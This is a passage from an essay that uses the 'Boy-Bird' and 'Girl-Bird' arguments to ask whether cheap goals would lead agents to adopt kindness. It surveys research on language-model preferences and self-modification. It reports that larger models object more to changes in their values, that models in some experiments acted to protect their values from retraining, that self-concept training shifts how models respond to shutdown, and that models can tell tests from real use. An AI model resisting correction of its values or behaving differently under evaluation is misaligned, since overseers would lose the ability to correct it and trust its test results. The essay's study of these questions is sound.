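This is good evidence that final goals can change, but it is less clear that anyone gained a value that didn't grow out of one they already had. Suppose a merchant who has never thought about slavery hears a former slave describe losing his children at an auction. The merchant is horrified because he can imagine losing his own, and he starts to consider the welfare of enslaved families in his decisions. But he already believed that nobody should take a child from loving parents, and he has extended this belief to more people. The cube maximizer could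 hear the same story and have no goal that it could extend in this way.

Some changes in values had little to do with reflection. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. The Mormon Church ended polygamy under pressure from the US government, after its president announced a revelation in 1890. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Children who grow up under a new rule may come to believe in it sincerely, so a society can acquire a value that none of its members chose.

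Low cost doesn't explain abolition very well either. Many slave owners stood to lose their fortunes, and some fought hard to keep them.

The price seems to matter more with animals. Many people dislike cruelty to chickens but still buy the cheapest chicken. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and that by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals. If an equally tasty substitute were cheaper, shoppers who cared a little about chickens would probably switch. Boy-Bird would be right about these shoppers, but they would be acting on a concern they already had.

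MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn against treating past moral change as proof that values improve on their own. People today learned their values from the modern world, so they will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. If a different country had industrialized first, or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people might now approve of different values. Enslaved people and women could also protest and organize on their own behalf, and animals such as chickens can't.

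### What rich people give away

Rich people are the closest human equivalent of an agent that can afford almost anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some reason for optimism because selfish spending usually reaches diminishing returns sooner than altruistic spending. A very rich person with even a weak wish to do good could therefore eventually spend most of their fortune on doing good.

Present giving is less encouraging. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 percent, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing that wealth. They give about $50 billion a year, which is around 6 percent of that return and 0.3 percent of their wealth. Across the population, the share of their money that richer people give is little or no larger than the share poorer people give, and within rich countries it may be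 smaller.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that selfish desires can be unlimited. Someone might consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. Rivals might compete to own the largest art installation in the galaxy. Such people could have practically unlimited wealth and still think they had none to spare.

Billionaires' donations only partly support Boy-Bird. A woman who makes a fortune and then endows an orchestra probably already liked music when she was poor, and her wealth only let her act on that liking.

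Some donors take up causes they had never heard of before they were rich. A distinction from MacAskill and Moorhouse may explain this. Suppose Alice believes that helping the poor is the best thing she can do. If she wants to help the poor for their own sake, she would keep doing so even if she learned that something else was better. If she wants to do whatever is best, she would change her plans, and she might look for arguments that she was wrong. Someone with this second motive could take up many causes as she became richer, because she already wants to find out what is worth caring about. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that few people are like this, and that most want more of the various things they already like.

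### Would reflection bring people's values together?

Advanced AI might help people think about their values far more carefully. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a person who can run billions of simulations of themselves, each reflecting for millions of years. They still doubt that people would end up agreeing.

People now agree on what to pursue partly because goods such as health and money help with many goals. With better technology, they could pursue those goals more exactly and would start to disagree. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters might want to turn life into a uniform state of bliss. Someone who thinks people should get what they want might be appalled, because a person in that state would hardly want anything.

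MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who start together and each walk 10 meters in any direction will still be close. If they walk 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart.

People might also refuse to follow the advice of their more reflective selves. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would consider it unjustifiable to favor their partner over a stranger. Many people would buy the present anyway. They might regard that future self as an alien whose opinions they don't want to share.

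If people who start out so similar might not agree after reflection, it would be surprising if aliens all came to share the birds' tastes. But MacAskill and Moorhouse set a very demanding standard: they ask whether most people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future. Boy-Bird needs the aliens to add only a little humor or kindness, which they could do even if their values stayed very different in other ways.

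### Do larger models object to changes in their values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B." The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and an asteroid disaster. From these choices, Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility each model assigned to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in its answers.

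Larger models gave more consistent answers. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three outcomes showed circular preferences, in which a model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

Mazeika and colleagues then added outcomes in which a model's own preferences would change. Suppose a model's utilities are 2 for the fall in poverty, 0.1 for the kayak and 0 for ten dollars (made-up numbers). One new outcome describes a future in which the model prefers the kayak to the fall in poverty, a reversal of size 2 − 0.1, or 1.9. In another, the model prefers the ten dollars to the kayak, a reversal of size 0.1.

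The researchers measured the correlation between the size of each reversal and how much the model liked the future that contained it. A low correlation means the model objects more to large changes in its preferences than to small ones. The correlation fell as models got larger, so larger models seemed less willing to accept deep changes to their values.

This is what Girl-Bird would expect of an agent that judges a new goal by its present ones. But there is a simpler explanation. A future self that would rather have a kayak than reduce poverty sounds unpleasant to almost anyone, and a larger model may just be better at noticing this. Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. In some other experiments, though, models have behaved in ways that would protect their values from retraining.

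The test also involved swapping preferences, whereas Boy-Bird wants the aliens to add one. Models that object strongly to large changes may hardly object to small ones, and a sense of humor would probably count as small, but objecting only weakly to a new goal doesn't give a model a reason to adopt it.

### Are these preferences real?

Having to pick an answer may have created some of the models' preferences. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models say they had no preference or that it depended, they gave one of these neutral answers in 48 to 100 percent of stated choices, depending on the model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes the assumption that each model has one ranking obscured by random noise. It finds that the inconsistencies follow patterns, as though a model used several rankings.

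The link between ability and consistency does seem real. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticizes outcomes like the kayak as abstract or unrealistic, and instead looks at which real-world tasks models choose. More capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences.

A more serious problem is that a model's stated preferences may not motivate it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models, which were consistent enough to predict about 94 percent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving animals of a certain species. A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was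 at stake.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Urges the model to make an effort, or doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offers an outcome the model ranked high or low | 51.2% |
| Offers a harmful outcome or none | 40.5% |

The models could write better when urged to, but they didn't do so for the outcomes they claimed to prefer. The 51.2 percent is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor, although they did write worse when winning would fund something harmful. Either way, Boy-Bird's argument depends on an agent that will give something up for what it prefers, and these models didn't even put in more effort.

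A model's objections to change may also depend on what it thinks it is. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on short dialogues about the word "I." One version of each model learned that "I" meant its weights, the numbers that make up its network. Other versions learned that "I" meant their goal, their preferences, their model family or the program running at that moment. The training text expressed no wishes or value judgments.

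Hao and Ho then described a plan to replace or end one of these things. Models that identified with their preferences rejected a plan to change those preferences 24 percentage points more often than before the training. For models that identified with their goal, the increase was 8 points. But when the plan was to shut the model down and give its work to an identical copy, the models that identified with their goal agreed 95 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for untrained models. This fits Bostrom's view that an agent may care more about its goals than about its survival.

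All these choices were hypothetical. They suggest that a few factual statements about the self can affect which changes a model accepts, so training may strongly influence how much a model tends to keep its goals.

### What models say they would change about themselves

In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different. Its reply listed a better memory of earlier conversations and a better grasp of ambiguity and emotion. The stated reason was that these changes would make it a better assistant, and the list didn't include a new final goal.

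Yudkowsky and Soares don't take a language model's answer to this question seriously, because language models will also generate claims that they are hungry, or that they met someone years ago while on vacation with an ex-wife. A model trained on human text can generate a plausible statement of a wish whether or not it has that wish.

AI companies have begun to interview their models more systematically. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) describes Anthropic's 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model and its safety tests that includes an assessment of the model's welfare. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a commentary on a later model, says that Anthropic relies extensively on its models' self-reports. It argues that the later model answered welfare questions as if it had learned in training how to answer them.

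The answers can also change with what a model has just read. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on another Anthropic model, reports that the model put the chance that its own interests matter morally at 41 percent. After it read a draft of its system card and other internal documents, its estimate fell to between 15 and 35 percent. Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, though this had so far affected its behavior only modestly.

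A model that tells an interviewer it wants to be kinder might be repeating its training, guessing what the interviewer hopes to hear, or reporting a real wish. Even a real wish would be a preference the model already had, which Girl-Bird says it would need.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. In each of 54 runs, a model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one and tested it in conversations. It could then adopt the draft and continue, or declare that it had finished. Each model had to make itself happier in some runs and better in others, and could do whatever it liked in the rest.

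Adding a goal took these models almost no effort, since a line about humor is only a few words. When they could do as they liked, they mostly wrote down values that are typical of AI assistants. In an average run, 91 percent of the prompts mentioned helpfulness, 67 percent curiosity and 63 percent honesty. The search also counted some unrelated words, so the true figures may be lower. In 15 of these 18 runs, the models decided they had finished, so they apparently didn't keep adding goals just because there was room.

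Grok-4 came closer to what Boy-Bird predicts. In the runs where it had to improve itself, it kept adding worthy causes to its prompt, such as accessibility, sustainability and mental health, and never declared itself finished. In one revision, it added "health literacy" to a list and called this a genuine step forward. But when it could choose what to do, it stopped in all three runs. It seems to have kept adding values because its instructions told it to improve, and it chose values that people often praise in writing.

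A new prompt may also have no effect on what a model does. In one run, GPT-4o revised its prompt 101 times, often by replacing one enthusiastic adjective with another. Stroganov generated answers with the old and new prompts for 20 of these revisions, and GPT-4o couldn't reliably prefer either answer in any of them. Grok-4 couldn't choose in 12 out of 20 comparisons. Each model was judging the effects of prompts it had written, so it may have missed some differences.

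Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents a short statement of values and had them improve a program over 15 sessions. One statement encouraged bold changes, for example, and another favored caution. On one task, the researchers also let the agents rewrite these values. Most of the rewritten statements became highly specific to the task and grew to several times their original length. The agents seem to have treated their values as a means of doing the task, much as the cube maximizer would.

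The agents didn't always choose good tools. Those that started with the bold values did worse when they could rewrite them than when they couldn't, while those that started with the cautious values did better. So an agent can judge a change by what it already wants and still end up with less of it.

A model's goals can also shift without any decision to change them, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) set out to measure it in agents built from language models in *Technical Report*, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) argues that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. Stroganov saw something similar in a GPT-4o run that aimed at happiness. An early prompt said that an AI doesn't experience emotions as humans do, but the run ended with talk of finding deep joy in "the boundless dance of existence." An agent that drifted into kindness this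 way wouldn't have weighed the price and decided that kindness was worth adding.

### A more direct test

No present AI system has both the ability to freely edit its own goals and more resources than it can use. A model that rewrites its prompt leaves its network unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares note that today's AIs understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons.

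A better experiment would first measure what an agent cares about by what it gives up, rather than by what it says. The experimenters would then give it far more resources than it normally had and offer it new goals, such as enjoying jokes, helping strangers and collecting nests of nine stones. Adopting a goal would have to change the agent's behavior long afterward. They would gradually lower the resources needed to adopt each goal to zero, without suggesting that the agent ought to improve itself.

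If Girl-Bird is right, lowering the price would lead the agent to adopt more goals only if its earlier choices had already shown some preference for them. At a price of zero, it might adopt others at random, but it would be as likely to choose the nests as the jokes. If Boy-Bird is right, the agent would start choosing jokes and kindness as the price fell, even though it had never given up anything for them before.

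Language models would be poor subjects for this experiment because they learned from human writing, which often praises humor and kindness. A model that chose either might only be showing a preference it picked up in training. The experimenters would need an agent with a much narrower goal, and would need to check carefully that it hadn't acquired any others. If that agent still chose kindness over nine-stone nests, Girl-Bird would have to explain why.
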